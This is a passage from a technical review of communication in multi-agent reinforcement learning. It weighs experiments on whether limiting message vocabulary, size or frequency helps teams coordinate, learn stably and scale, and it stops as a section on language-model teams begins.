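where S is the squared length of ∇log π(a | h). Suppose one message makes two equally likely actions worth 12 and 11, and another makes them worth 8 and 7. Nearly all the variation comes from the message, which doesn't help the agent choose between the actions. The baseline subtracts 11.5 in the first case and 7.5 in the second, leaving 0.5 and −0.5 both times.

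They also added a term that pulls each agent's policy towards the actions its critic rates highly. Without this term, critics that use messages must learn from the experience of agents that act without them.

Zhu and colleagues added both changes to two existing systems and tested them on four StarCraft battles and two traffic junctions. Both systems won more often in all four battles, and the one that extends IPPO, a standard method, beat every other method in three. Across eight runs, the variation in its gradient size fell by a third to a half in two battles and by more in the other tasks.

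These results are better evidence that the remedy works than that it works for the stated reason. The theorem is about the variance of a single gradient estimate, but the experiments measure how much gradient size varies between runs, which will also be low if the gradients are small. On this measure, the centralised method MAPPO varied more than the unmodified IPPO system on three of the six tasks, although the theorem suggests the opposite.

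In the theorem, the variance depends on how much Q changes with the message, not on how many bits the message has, and two symbols can change Q as much as a long vector can. A small vocabulary would make learning steadier only by removing variation that the receiver doesn't need, and the baseline removes some of that variation without shortening the messages. Zhu and colleagues leave continuous messages to future work, so their results don't show whether discrete or continuous messages are noisier.

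### When a shorter message also weakens the policy

In systems such as CommNet, IC3Net and CommFormer, agents use the same vector for their messages and their own decisions. If a designer cuts that vector from 64 numbers to one, the single number can still identify the room with the exit, but it must also hold everything the sender needs to choose its own moves. The team does worse, which can be mistaken for evidence that short messages hurt.

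The system SLIM, from Canesse and colleagues, separates the two. At each step:

1. An encoder turns the agent's observation into a vector for the agent's own use.
2. A second network compresses that vector into a message of d numbers, which the agent broadcasts.
3. The agent adds the messages from all agents to a store of past messages, and an attention layer weighs them by relevance to produce a summary.
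4. The policy chooses an action from the agent's own full vector and the summary.

The designer can reduce d without changing the vector in step 1, and switch off the store when the agents' current observations together reveal the full state. SLIM trains with MAPPO, whose centralised critic sees all the agents' encoded observations.

Canesse and colleagues first gave every system the same large budget of β = 64, or 2,048 bits per step. In predator–prey, agents with limited sight search for a stationary target. In the traffic junction, cars that see nothing must avoid each other. In navigation, agents that can't see each other must reach their own goals without colliding.

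| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey, easy (steps, lower is better) | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Predator–prey, medium (steps, lower is better) | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Traffic junction, easy (% success) | 31.2 | 85.8 | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99.3 |
| Traffic junction, medium (% success) | 77.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
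| Navigation (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | Did not converge | 0.81 |

Success at the easy junction ranged from 31% to 99% with identical bandwidth. CommNet did far better at the medium junction than at the easy one, which message size can't explain. Its results at the easy junction had a standard deviation of 19 points across four runs, so training probably failed in some of them.

They then retrained every system at seven budgets, halving from 64 numbers to one. CommFormer was close to SLIM at β = 64 but fell well behind as the budget shrank. CommNet and IC3Net either did poorly throughout or collapsed quickly, and TarMAC declined everywhere except in navigation. SLIM lost a little at the traffic junction under the tightest budgets and otherwise held up. In predator–prey, cutting its messages from 64 numbers to eight lengthened the search from 4.97 to 5.01 steps on the easy version and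 from 12.57 to 13.1 on the medium one. Switching off the message store at eight numbers had a larger effect, lengthening the medium search to 14.3 steps.

The most useful part of the study compares SLIM with itself at different message lengths, because nothing else changes. Shorter messages reduced performance slightly, which does not support the idea that tighter limits improve coordination. However, even a single 32-bit number allows about four billion different messages. With two-bit messages in the RAVEN experiments, an untuned SLIM did barely better than agents without messages.

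The comparison with the other systems is harder to interpret. TarMAC keeps its messages separate from its policy, and its performance declined too, so sharing a vector can't be the whole reason the others declined. TarMAC's messages arrive a step late, and it has no store of past messages. Canesse and colleagues tested SLIM without its store, but they didn't test it with a shared vector, which would have isolated the effect they describe. They also tuned SLIM's training settings, while most of the other systems kept their published ones. With 20 agents in navigation, SLIM scored 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02, a gap that looks more like the result of failed training than of too little bandwidth.

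### Changing only the channel

To measure the effect of message size, a researcher has to compare teams that differ only in how many distinct messages they can send. The teams should have policy networks of the same size, receive messages at the same time, and learn from the same losses. The researcher should also tune the continuous and limited teams with equal effort, preferably at every message size, because settings that suit a message of 64 numbers may not suit a single symbol. The comparison can't be perfectly matched, because training a discrete channel requires Gumbel-softmax or a copied gradient and training a continuous one doesn't. The closest alternative is to try several ways of training the symbols and give the continuous team every extra loss that doesn't depend on quantisation.

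The learning algorithm can also change how much messages help. *HiComm* (2026) reports results for three communication methods on the CC4 benchmark. When each agent trained its own critic (IPPO), agents without messages reached a return of 1,436, and messages added 81 to 187 points. With a centralised critic (MAPPO), agents without messages reached only 990, and messages added 564 to 951 points. Of the three methods, T2MAC was the best under IPPO and the worst under MAPPO, so a study that used only one of these algorithms would have given a misleading ranking.

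Farooq and Iqbal come closer to a fair comparison than most. They tried 100 combinations of settings, with five runs each, for every rival system. Their system, which sends 4-bit symbols through a learned gate, succeeded in 38.8% of search-and-rescue episodes. Agents that shared their complete observations succeeded in 35.2%, and enlarging their network to have as many weights as the symbol system raised this to 36.1%. Agents that sent compressed continuous messages succeeded in 28.8%.

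The lead over the enlarged network is weak evidence that small messages help. Its p-value, the probability of seeing a gap this large if the systems were equally good, was 0.048, and Farooq and Iqbal set their threshold at 0.01. The two systems also differ in more than capacity, because only one has a gate and penalties for sending. A team that sent messages on a fixed schedule, using about as many bits as the gated team, succeeded only 26.5% of the time, so learning when to send mattered a great deal.

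They come closest to changing only capacity when they test three vocabulary sizes within their own system. The teams used 600, 800 and 1,201 bits per episode and succeeded 36.2%, 38.8% and 39.1% of the time. The largest vocabulary did best, though its lead over the middle one is much smaller than the variation between runs.

Another way to change only capacity is to train each system once and then test it on channels of several widths, as Vindbjerg and colleagues did. This measures how well an existing code works on a narrower channel, but not how well agents could do if they had learned a code for that channel from the start, as SLIM's agents did at each budget.

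Results from one task may not hold for another. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared existing methods, found that none was best for every problem, and called for standardised benchmarks. Farooq and Iqbal were careful about tuning, but their comparison covers only one simulated environment.

A fair test could also help explain why a small vocabulary succeeds. If limiting messages helps only by making training more stable, the advantage should shrink once the team using continuous messages has an equally good training method. If the advantage remains, the limit itself is probably the cause.

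## Does limiting messages raise team performance?

On navigation and escape tasks, teams with a small vocabulary have usually done about as well as teams that send continuous messages, or somewhat worse, and seldom better. A fair test would change only how many distinct messages the agents can send. No experiment on these tasks fully does this, so other differences between the teams also affect the comparison.

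### Spreading out and escaping together

Liu and colleagues tested their adjustable quantisers on two cooperative tasks. In SimpleSpread, three agents have to cover three landmarks on a flat surface without colliding. Each agent sees only part of the surface, and at each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. In GhostRun, the agents are drones that each see the patch of ground below them, and the team has to get away from ghosts that move at random.

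The reward in GhostRun gives the drones a shared goal of escaping the ghosts. According to *Coordinating Policies Among Multiple Agents via an Intelligent Communication Channel* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022), each drone loses one point at every step, plus one point for every ghost in the team's view. If one drone has two ghosts in view and another has one, every drone gets −4. A drone that has found a safe spot keeps losing points until its teammates get away too, so it benefits from helping them.

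The quantisers act on the blend of messages each agent receives, not on the messages it sends. The fixed quantiser had one segment and 16 codebook entries, so the blend reached the policy as one of 16 symbols, or 4 bits. The adjustable quantisers could use one, two or four segments and 16, 64 or 256 entries, giving 4 to 32 bits.

On SimpleSpread, both adjustable versions beat the fixed quantiser. On GhostRun, the version that runs its quantisers in sequence beat the fixed quantiser, and the other version tied with it. Liu and colleagues present these results as curves, and their text does not give the scores, the number of training runs or the GhostRun team size.

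These results only weakly support tight limits. The fixed quantiser is the same size as the smallest setting in the pool, so agents with adjustable quantisers always had at least as much capacity. Their lead may mean that varying message size helps, but it could equally mean that 4 bits were too few. Neither task included a team with unquantised messages, which would have shown whether either limit helped.

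The paper's 2023 version, *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization for Heterogeneous Representational Coarseness*, does compare quantised and continuous messages, but only inside single networks. Liu, Lamb and colleagues scored each network on how well it predicted the movement of objects. The fixed quantiser beat continuous messages on five of the eight tasks and lost on three. Its largest lead was on the Atari game Berzerk, where it scored 0.584 and the continuous network scored 0.436. The continuous network's results there varied by ±0.250, against ±0.011 for the quantised one, so much of the lead may come from continuous networks that trained badly in some runs.

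GhostRun may also be a poor task for measuring the effect of message size. *Coordinating Policies Among Multiple Agents via an Intelligent Communication Channel* compared teams whose agents sent continuous messages to every teammate, teams that sent no messages, and teams that wrote to and read from a shared memory, which the paper calls a facilitator. The facilitator teams did about 45% better than both of the others, which implies that continuous messages were little better than no messages.

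The facilitator could count as a kind of limit because it has a fixed number of memory slots, and its designers describe it as a bottleneck that keeps only relevant information. But the slots hold vectors of real numbers and persist from step to step, so the gain could also come from remembering earlier messages.

Duan and colleagues' agents outperformed agents with wider channels, as did IMAC on a landmark task much like SimpleSpread. In both cases, though, the agents being compared differed in their training as well as their messages.

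### Varying the vocabulary in three games

*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to a fair test, because it compares continuous messages with many vocabulary sizes inside one system. Each agent's network turns its observation into a list of scores. In the continuous teams, agents broadcast the scores themselves. In the discrete teams, they broadcast one of two things:

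- A single symbol, which is the position of the highest score. A list of b scores gives a vocabulary of b symbols.
- A string of b bits, each set by comparing two scores.

Receivers weight the messages by relevance and add them up. The researchers trained every version five times on each of three games.

The simplest game has five levers. In each round, the game draws five agents at random from a pool of 20 or 100, and each one knows only its own number. They exchange one message and then each pull a lever. The reward is the share of levers that somebody pulled, so the team scores highest when each agent pulls a different one. Pulling levers at random earns an average reward of 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 0.67.

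In the second game, four predators chase four prey on a 7-by-7 grid. Two predators have to be next to a prey to catch it, which earns 10 points. If a predator tries alone, the team loses 0.5 points. Each predator sees two cells in every direction but can't see its teammates.

In the third game, three simulated two-legged robots carry a long package together. The researchers removed each robot's sensor readings about its neighbours, so the robots could learn about each other only through messages.

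| Game | Continuous messages | One symbol | Bit string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers | Best, whatever the length | Got worse beyond 128 symbols | Improved with length, and 32 bits were the best discrete option |
| Predators and prey | Best | Slightly better than bit strings with the same vocabulary size | Matched continuous messages at 32 bits |
| Walking robots | Poor with 4 numbers, best with 16 | About as good as continuous messages, and best with 32 symbols | Worse than both, and got worse with length |

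The walking robots give the strongest support for a small vocabulary. Sending one of 32 symbols, which takes 5 bits, worked about as well as sending 16 real numbers, which takes 512 bits at the usual precision. In the other two games, the discrete teams beat teams without messages but mostly did worse than continuous ones. Strings of 32 bits, which allow about four billion messages, closed the gap for the predators but not in the levers game.

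The levers game needs far fewer. With 32 symbols, there are enough to give each of the 20 participants its own. The five agents in a round could then rank themselves by symbol number and pull the lever that matches their rank. The difficulty is learning such a code. If each participant picked a symbol at random, all 20 symbols would be different 0.04% of the time with a vocabulary of 32, 21% of the time with 128, and almost always with 32-bit messages. Spare symbols make a usable code easier to find, as in the four-room building.

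Very large vocabularies of single symbols also hurt performance. The levers teams got worse beyond 128 symbols, and with 256 the robots did worse than robots without messages or information about their neighbours. The researchers conclude that too much bandwidth harms learning. But 32-bit strings allow far more possible messages and were the best discrete option with the levers, so the harm more likely comes from the format. A receiver has to learn its response to each single symbol separately and gets few examples of rare ones, whereas every bit in a string appears in many messages.

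Even this comparison changes more than the channel. When agents send continuous scores, gradients from the receivers train the senders, but picking the highest score blocks those gradients. The researchers partly compensate by also feeding each agent's scores into its own policy, so senders in the discrete teams learn scores mainly to help choose their own actions. A discrete team may then trail because of how its senders learn, as RIAL trailed DIAL.

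The second difference favours the discrete teams. Each receiver's policy also takes in its attention weights, which measure how relevant it finds each teammate. These weights are real numbers computed from every agent's encoded observation, so they carry information outside the symbols. When the researchers replaced them with equal weights in the predator game, performance fell much more for discrete teams than for continuous ones. They suggest that continuous messages can make up for missing weights. Another possible reason is that the discrete teams were getting some of their information from the weights, in which case the results overstate how well teams can do with only a few symbols.

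### Symbols from an agent's own activations

*ClusterComm* (Müller, Turalic and colleagues, 2024) does not train the sender to communicate. Each agent learns separately, with its own network and no access to its teammates' gradients or observations. It uses k-means to group similar activations from a late layer of its network, then sends the number of the group its current activations belong to. The idea is that these activations already summarise what the agent sees and intends to do.

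The network keeps changing as it learns, and running k-means from scratch after each update would shuffle the group numbers. A symbol that meant "I'm going left" could then mean something else. A version of k-means that moves the group centres gradually keeps the numbering steadier.

They used 8 or 16 groups, so a message takes 3 or 4 bits. They compared four kinds of message against agents that send none:

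- The group number.
- The group number after rescaling the activations to the same length, so that only their direction counts.
- The group's centre, a vector of real numbers.
- The full activations.

All agents saw a 5-by-5 area. The table gives the success rate over 1,000 test episodes, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Task | No messages | Group number | Group number, rescaled | Group centre | Full activations |
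|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, 2 agents | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Bottleneck, 3 agents | 93% | 98% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Bottleneck, 4 agents | 97% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Closed rooms | 49% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Foraging | 87% | 92% | 93% | 88% | 98% |
| Red and blue doors | 63% | 75% | 83% | 88% | 91% |

In the bottleneck task, agents have to pass each other through a gap one cell wide. Agents without messages succeeded at least 93% of the time, which leaves almost no room for messages of any size to help. With four agents, teams that sent symbols finished in 17.8 steps on average, slightly faster than the 19.0 for teams that sent full activations. Teams without messages took 18.7, so it is hard to conclude much from the difference.

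In the closed rooms task, a speaker sees a target corner, and a listener in another room has to walk to the opposite corner of its own room. Listeners succeeded every time with every kind of message. Without messages they succeeded 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing between two corners, so the task may need only one bit. The tie between message types therefore shows only that three bits were enough.

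The remaining tasks are harder. In foraging, two agents must stand beside the same apple and decide to pick it up at the same time. Sending full activations cut the average episode from 60.3 steps to 47.5, while sending the group number cut it to 55.5, which is 37% of the improvement. In the doors task, which Lin and colleagues also used, sending the group number gave 43% of the gain in success rate from sending full activations. The limit clearly hurt performance in both tasks. The tables don't report the spread across the ten repetitions, so small gaps may not mean much, but these are large.

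In the doors task, agents that sent their group's centre succeeded 88% of the time, while agents that sent its number succeeded 75% of the time. The number of possible messages can't explain the difference, because at any given moment both the centre and the number identify only the sender's group. The centre is a vector, and similar groups have nearby vectors, so what a receiver learns about one group may carry over to its neighbours. The numbers reach receivers in a format where group 3 is no closer to group 4 than to group 12.

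Sending a group's number worked better in foraging and with three agents in the bottleneck. In closed rooms, teams that sent numbers learned more steadily. Müller and colleagues explain that a group's number often stays the same after an update while its centre moves. Such symbols are therefore more stable, but they don't show which meanings are close to each other.

### Ties in performance, differences in reliability

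Agents with a learned codebook and agents that sent 64 real numbers also performed similarly in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), all completing between 70% and 74% of their tasks. But the codebook agents were easier to verify. To prove properties of the trained agents, the researchers trained decision trees to imitate each one, then passed the trees to a program that checks every situation the team can reach. The trees for the codebook agents copied their decisions 11.6 to 13.2 percentage points more accurately, and the checks ran three to four times faster.

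The checker works only with a finite set of messages, so the researchers sorted the continuous messages into 128 groups. This probably didn't put continuous messages at an unfair disadvantage, since trees trained on the original numbers were about as inaccurate, matching 85.1% of decisions, and using 64, 256 or 512 groups made little difference. The researchers add that other kinds of checker might narrow the gap.

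*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) reports that continuous and discrete messages reached similar accuracy on examples held out of training. However, 5 of 20 training runs with continuous messages collapsed, compared with none of the 20 with discrete messages. If both kinds were equally reliable, a split this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The agents answered questions about physical properties instead of moving around, so the result is only indirect evidence about navigation.

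That fits the argument that discrete messages help by making training more stable. How a study reports such results also matters. Discrete messages will look better if the average includes collapsed runs, but they will tie with continuous messages if the researcher picks the best runs. The best-run comparison is the relevant one for someone who can train a team several times and keep the best one.

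### How many symbols a route needs

The right vocabulary size depends on how many different things the receiver might have to do. Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, measured this in a navigation task with 5-by-5 grids. A sender sees the goal and picks one symbol at the start. The receiver begins in the centre, sees its own position and the symbol, and must reach the goal. Both get a reward of 1 if it does. Every step carries a fixed chance of ending the episode, so shorter routes have a higher expected reward.

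The experiments used five layouts with different walls, and between 3 and 64 possible messages. Each pair of agents learned from reward alone, with no gradient passing between them. In some versions, several senders each contributed one symbol, so 16 possible messages could come from one sender with 16 symbols or two senders with four each.

In four of the layouts, the return rose with each added message up to about eight or nine, then levelled off. In the Pong layout, the return peaked at about four messages and fell with more than five.

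The empty grid has 24 possible goals, so naming each one takes 24 symbols. But a symbol can also stand for a route that takes the receiver through several cells. Eight cells lie exactly three steps from the centre, and a shortest route passes through only one of them, so the sender needs at least eight routes. Eight are also enough to cover the whole grid, so three bits serve the receiver as well as the exact location would. In Pong, walls leave only four such routes.

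With fewer symbols, the receiver has to search. When the sender had four symbols, it divided the empty grid into four equal areas, and the receiver walked through every cell of the area the sender indicated. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal if the receiver follows the best plan for each vocabulary and the episode doesn't end early.

| Messages available | What a message tells the receiver | Average steps to the goal |
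|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, so it searches the whole grid | 12.5 |
| 4 | Which six cells to search | 3.5 |
| 8 | Which shortest route to follow | 2.5 |
| 24 | Where the goal is | 2.5 |

The first two bits save nine steps, the third saves one, and further bits save none. This fits the view that a limit hurts performance only below some threshold, which is 3 bits for this task and 2 bits in Pong.

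In most of the curves, the return stayed level as the vocabulary grew from nine symbols to 64, so a tighter limit doesn't seem to have helped. The exception is Pong, where extra symbols lowered the return. Kajić and colleagues don't explain the drop. They also chose the best learning and exploration rates from a search of about 180,000 runs, which would tend to hide any trouble that larger vocabularies cause in an untuned system.

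The extra symbols did change what the messages meant. With three or four symbols, each one stood for a region, such as the left side or one room. With nine, most stood for a route, and as the vocabulary grew further, senders increasingly gave each goal its own symbol. Two senders with two symbols each often split the work, one reporting up or down and the other left or right, though neither could see the other's message.

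The experiment has no team with continuous messages, so it can't show whether discrete messages work better than continuous ones. It compares pairs of agents with a single agent that sees the goal and walks to it alone. Pairs often learned faster than this agent. Kajić and colleagues attribute the difference to the single agent's settings, which they hadn't tuned extensively, so it may not mean that messages are better than complete information.

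### Limiting how often agents speak

The best evidence that a limit raised performance comes from limiting the number of messages rather than their size. Farooq and Iqbal trained four versions of their search-and-rescue team, all with the same 16 symbols, and varied only whether the agents lost reward for sending messages and whether the training loss penalised an open gate.

| Penalty on sending | Success rate | Bits per episode |
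|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 2,891 |
| Lower reward only | 37.1% | 1,245 |
| Training loss only | 36.8% | 1,090 |
| Both | 38.8% | 800 |

At 4 bits per message, the four agents cut their messages from about 720 per episode to 200 and found more of their targets. The table counts successes, so fewer penalties alone wouldn't raise the team's score. Agents with both penalties sent messages mostly when they found a target, met an obstacle or got in each other's way, and almost none while moving normally.

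They also changed how easily the gate opened. The standard setting, which used 800 bits, had the highest success rate. A gate that opened more readily used 1,201 bits and succeeded 35.2% of the time, 3.6 points below the standard. Stricter gates used 450 and 200 bits and succeeded 32.1% and 18.9% of the time. The standard gate's lead over the looser one is nearly three standard errors across the eight runs, so it is probably real, but it comes from one simulated task. The result also concerns how often agents stay silent, and the larger vocabulary in the same study did no worse than the standard one.

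Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam (2026), in *Early to Share, Late to Save*, tested a strict limit on the number of messages in a more realistic setting. Two agents follow a written instruction through photographic models of real buildings. One walks the whole route, while the other starts halfway along it and sees the area near the goal first. Each may send at most B messages per episode, and each message is a vector of 512 numbers. Three messages take up to 49,152 bits, so the study limits how often agents speak but barely restricts what they say.

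A small network decides when to send a message. To train it, the researchers first let both agents navigate without messages. They marked each step where one agent chose the wrong move while its partner chose the right one, and taught the network to send at those steps. They then trained both agents further with the network in place.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent with the full route stopped within three metres of the goal.

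| Agents | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 43.2% | 9.2% |
| Two agents, no messages | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Two agents, up to 3 messages each | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Two agents, unlimited messages | 20.1% | 8.9% |

Three messages did exactly as well as unlimited ones, but unlimited messages did no better than none, so the result isn't strong evidence for a tight budget. The differences of 0.8 points in familiar buildings and 0.2 in new ones are small, and standard deviations across the three runs were up to 0.4 points. Gupta and colleagues also mistakenly write that 8.9% exceeds the 9.2% of the agent alone. In familiar buildings, the agent alone succeeded more than twice as often as either kind of pair.

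Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents must navigate competently before messages can help them. The sending rule may add to the problem. As the paper defines it, a step is marked for the agent that was wrong, and that agent then broadcasts its own vector. Its partner, which knew the right move, receives a message it didn't need, while the agent that was wrong gets no information from the exchange.

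Since success rates didn't change, the paper instead measures how similar the two agents' internal states are. With three messages, the trained network raised this similarity by 0.072, compared with 0.020 for sending at random steps and 0.017 for sending when the agent was least certain. The network sent most of its messages in the first three steps. Sending at every step until the messages ran out did slightly better, at 0.078, so on this measure learning when to send gave no benefit beyond sending early. The researchers also acknowledge that similar internal states don't guarantee good navigation, since two agents can agree when both are lost.

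## Do limited messages help as the team grows?

Limiting messages could help a growing team by reducing network traffic, making it easier for many agents to learn together, or letting agents trained in a small team keep working in a larger one. Success at one doesn't guarantee the others. A team whose messages fit within the network's capacity may still fail to learn, and a team of eight that learns well may stop coordinating when a ninth agent joins.

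### The load on the network

When every agent in a team of n broadcasts, each message goes to n − 1 teammates, which makes n(n − 1) deliveries per step. A team of eight makes 56 deliveries. If each message holds 64 numbers at 32 bits, or 2,048 bits in total, those deliveries take 114,688 bits per step, compared with 224 bits for 4-bit messages.

| Agents | Deliveries per step | Bits, 2,048-bit messages | Bits, 4-bit messages | Bits, 4-bit messages to three teammates only |
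|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 24,576 | 48 | 48 |
| 8 | 56 | 114,688 | 224 | 96 |
| 16 | 240 | 491,520 | 960 | 192 |
| 170 | 28,730 | 58,839,040 | 114,920 | 2,040 |

The small vocabulary divides the load by 512 at every team size, but the load still grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Going from 8 agents to 16 multiplies it by 4.3 with either kind of message, and 170 agents sending 4-bit messages create about as much traffic as 8 agents sending long vectors. Limiting the number of recipients slows the growth. If each agent sends to only three teammates, doubling the team just doubles the load. A gate that opens in a fixed share of steps lowers the load without changing how it grows. For a gate to slow the growth, agents would have to send messages less often in larger teams.

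On a shared radio channel, one transmission can reach every agent in range. Eight agents sending 4-bit messages then transmit 8 × 4 = 32 bits per step, and this total grows only in proportion to the team size. Each agent still has to process n − 1 messages, so the team's total processing grows with the square of the team size.

### A gate and sixteen symbols

Farooq and Iqbal's search-and-rescue system limits both what agents send and when. The agents look for three to five targets on a 20-by-20 grid with moving obstacles, and each sees a 5-by-5 area. At each step, an agent's gate network estimates whether a message is worth sending from the agent's observation, its memory, and a summary of recent communication. The summary covers the messages the agent received, how much of the bit budget it has used, how much coordination the task seems to need, and whether reward followed its earlier messages.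 If the estimate exceeds 0.5, the agent broadcasts one of 16 symbols.

Each agent estimates the team's bandwidth use from its own sending rate, so the gate needs no extra messages. During training, an information penalty like IMAC's applies to the agents' vectors before quantisation. Each codebook entry moves towards a running average of the vectors that the agents assign to it, instead of learning by gradient. Fewer than 5% of the entries fell out of use, and the entropy of the symbols was 3.1 bits out of a possible 4.

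With four agents, the system used 800 bits per episode, 71.4% fewer than the 2,800 used by agents that broadcast their complete observations. The second figure is surprisingly low, since one 5-by-5 view at 32 bits per cell takes 800 bits, and 2,800 bits would cover only three or four views in an entire episode. Farooq and Iqbal's own agents also used about 2,800 bits when they sent 4-bit symbols without a penalty. The count for the broadcasting team therefore can't include full-precision views at every step, and the saving seems to come from sending fewer messages. Counting the views at full precision would show a much larger saving from the vocabulary.

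Farooq and Iqbal also trained teams of two, six and eight agents. They count the bits of each broadcast once, however many teammates receive it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures at 4 bits per message.

| Agents | Success rate | Bits sent per episode | Messages per agent | Bits delivered per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 421 | 53 | 421 |
| 4 | 38.8% | 800 | 50 | 2,399 |
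| 6 | 35.1% | 1,350 | 56 | 6,751 |
| 8 | 31.8% | 2,101 | 66 | 14,706 |

When the team grew from two agents to eight, the bits sent rose fivefold and the bits delivered rose 35-fold. Deliveries would have risen 28-fold if each agent had sent the same number of messages, but each sent about 25% more, so the gate did not slow the growth. Longer episodes may explain some of the extra messages, if teams that fail keep searching until time runs out.

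Success fell by 13.4 points over the same range. Farooq and Iqbal suggest this is because larger teams have more pairs of agents to coordinate, less overlap between the agents' views, and possibly too few symbols. The overlap explanation is odd, because eight views on a 20-by-20 grid should overlap more than two views would. A larger codebook for the team of eight would have tested whether 16 symbols were too few, but they varied the codebook size only with four agents.

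There are no reported results at the other sizes for broadcasting teams or teams without messages. The limit helped with growth if broadcasting teams lost more than 13.4 points, and hurt if they lost less. IMAC kept its lead over rival methods in teams of five and ten, but its penalty acts on continuous messages, not discrete ones.

Farooq and Iqbal trained a policy from scratch for each team size, using the same settings every time. Those settings may have suited four agents better than eight, which could account for part of the drop. The results also don't cover adding agents to a team that has finished training.

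### Learning what to say from a team of two

Designing a good code can take too much computation in a large team. The value-based methods described earlier group observations by how valuable they are to the team. Computing those values requires solving the task for all agents together, and the number of combinations of observations and actions multiplies with each new agent.

Mostaani, Vu and colleagues, in *Task-Oriented Communication Design at Scale*, published in 2024, avoid this by computing the values with only two agents. Their method, ESAIC, extends an earlier one called SAIC, and works in three stages:

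1. Two agents learn the task with unlimited communication. The algorithm then works out how valuable each observation is.
2. The algorithm sorts the observations into as many groups as there are symbols, putting observations with similar values together.
3. All N agents learn to act, using the group numbers as messages. The code no longer changes.

The value of an observation oᵢ is the return the team can expect when agent i sees it, averaged over what the others might see:

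V(oᵢ) = Σ p(o₋ᵢ) · E[return | oᵢ, o₋ᵢ]

Here o₋ᵢ is the other agents' observations and p(o₋ᵢ) is their probability. With R bits per message, the algorithm chooses 2ᴿ groups that minimise the total distance between each observation's value and the centre of its group.

Mostaani and colleagues tested the method on a rendezvous task. Agents on a grid each see only their own position, and the team earns its full reward only if they all enter the goal cell at the same step. If some arrive early, the episode ends with a smaller reward. An agent therefore needs to know how far the others are from the goal so that it can wait for them. If the goal is in the corner of a 3-by-3 grid, the other eight cells are one, two, three or four steps away. Cells at the same distance have the same value, so an agent only needs to send its distance, which takes two bits.

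Grouping by value suits this task unusually well. In the four-room building, if the teammate can reach every room equally quickly on average, the exit is equally valuable in each, so grouping by value would not lead the algorithm to give the rooms different symbols. RAVEN avoids this problem with averaged values.

ESAIC needs much less computation than SAIC as the team grows. SAIC uses all N agents in the first stage, so it has to learn a value for every combination of their observations and actions. On a 3-by-3 grid with five actions, each agent multiplies the table's size by 9 × 5 = 45, so the table grows from 2,025 entries with two agents to about 185 million with five. Mostaani and colleagues estimate that SAIC's first stage would take about 266 days with five agents. ESAIC's table has 2,025 entries at any team size.

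The code from two agents is useful to N agents only if the larger team would group the observations in the same way. The groups carry over if every value changes by the same positive factor and the same added constant, because this scales all the gaps equally. Mostaani and colleagues argue that it is enough for the larger team to rank the observations in the same order, but it isn't. Suppose three observations have values of 0, 1 and 10 for two agents, and the agents have two symbols. The algorithm groups 0 and 1 together. If the values for a larger team are 0, 9 and 10, the order is the same, but the algorithm groups the last two instead.

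In experiments with three agents on an 8-by-8 grid, ESAIC earned almost the same return as SAIC and learned about as fast. A central controller with unlimited communication did best but took about twice as long to converge. On 3-by-3 grids, ESAIC also performed about as well as SAIC with up to four agents. SAIC took too long to run with larger teams. With two agents on an 8-by-8 grid, performance was close to the best possible whenever both agents could send more than two bits per step, although identifying one of 64 cells takes six bits.

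These teams and grids are small, and the third stage still gets harder as agents join, because each agent has to learn what to do for every combination of its own position and the symbols it receives. The table shows how many entries each agent needs on the 3-by-3 grid.

| Agents | Messages that name one of 9 cells | Messages with 4 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 405 | 180 |
| 5 | 295,245 | 11,520 |
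| 10 | About 17.4 billion | About 11.8 million |

With the smaller vocabulary, learning takes 26 times less computation with five agents and nearly 1,500 times less with ten. The table still quadruples with each new agent, and Mostaani and colleagues expect this to become a serious bottleneck once teams reach ten or more. Neural networks don't need an entry for every combination, since what they learn from one can carry over to similar ones. A small vocabulary should therefore help them less than it helps table-based learning.

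### Adding agents after training

Agents can join a trained team only if the receiving network accepts any number of messages. Some networks place the incoming messages side by side, with a fixed number of inputs, so there is no room for a message from an extra agent. Averaging the messages, or weighting them by relevance and adding them up, solves this for vectors and symbols alike. If the newcomer runs a copy of the same network and codebook, the others already know what its symbols mean. (A newcomer that trained with a different team is a harder case.)

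However, averaging gives an important message less weight in a larger team. Suppose the codebook entry (0, 1) means "the exit is here" and (1, 0) means "nothing here", and only one teammate has found the exit. In a team of four, a receiver averages three messages and gets (0.67, 0.33). In a team of 16, it averages 15 and gets (0.93, 0.07), which is close to the (1, 0) it would get if nobody had found the exit.

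A small vocabulary doesn't prevent this. Quantising the blend of messages, as Liu and colleagues do, could make it worse. The average (0.67, 0.33) is nearer to (1, 0) than to (0, 1), so quantising would turn it into (1, 0) and lose the report of the exit even in the team of four. Relevance weights can keep the report if the network learns to give it most of the weight, but weights that work with three messages may not work with 15.

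RAVEN's success with added listeners doesn't test this, since each listener still receives a single message from the same speaker. Adding speakers would be harder, because every receiver would have more messages to combine.

### Teams of language models

Messages between language models are already discrete, because text is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary. Designers of language-model teams instead limit the number of tokens, to save computation and to keep messages from filling the limited amount of text a model can read at once.

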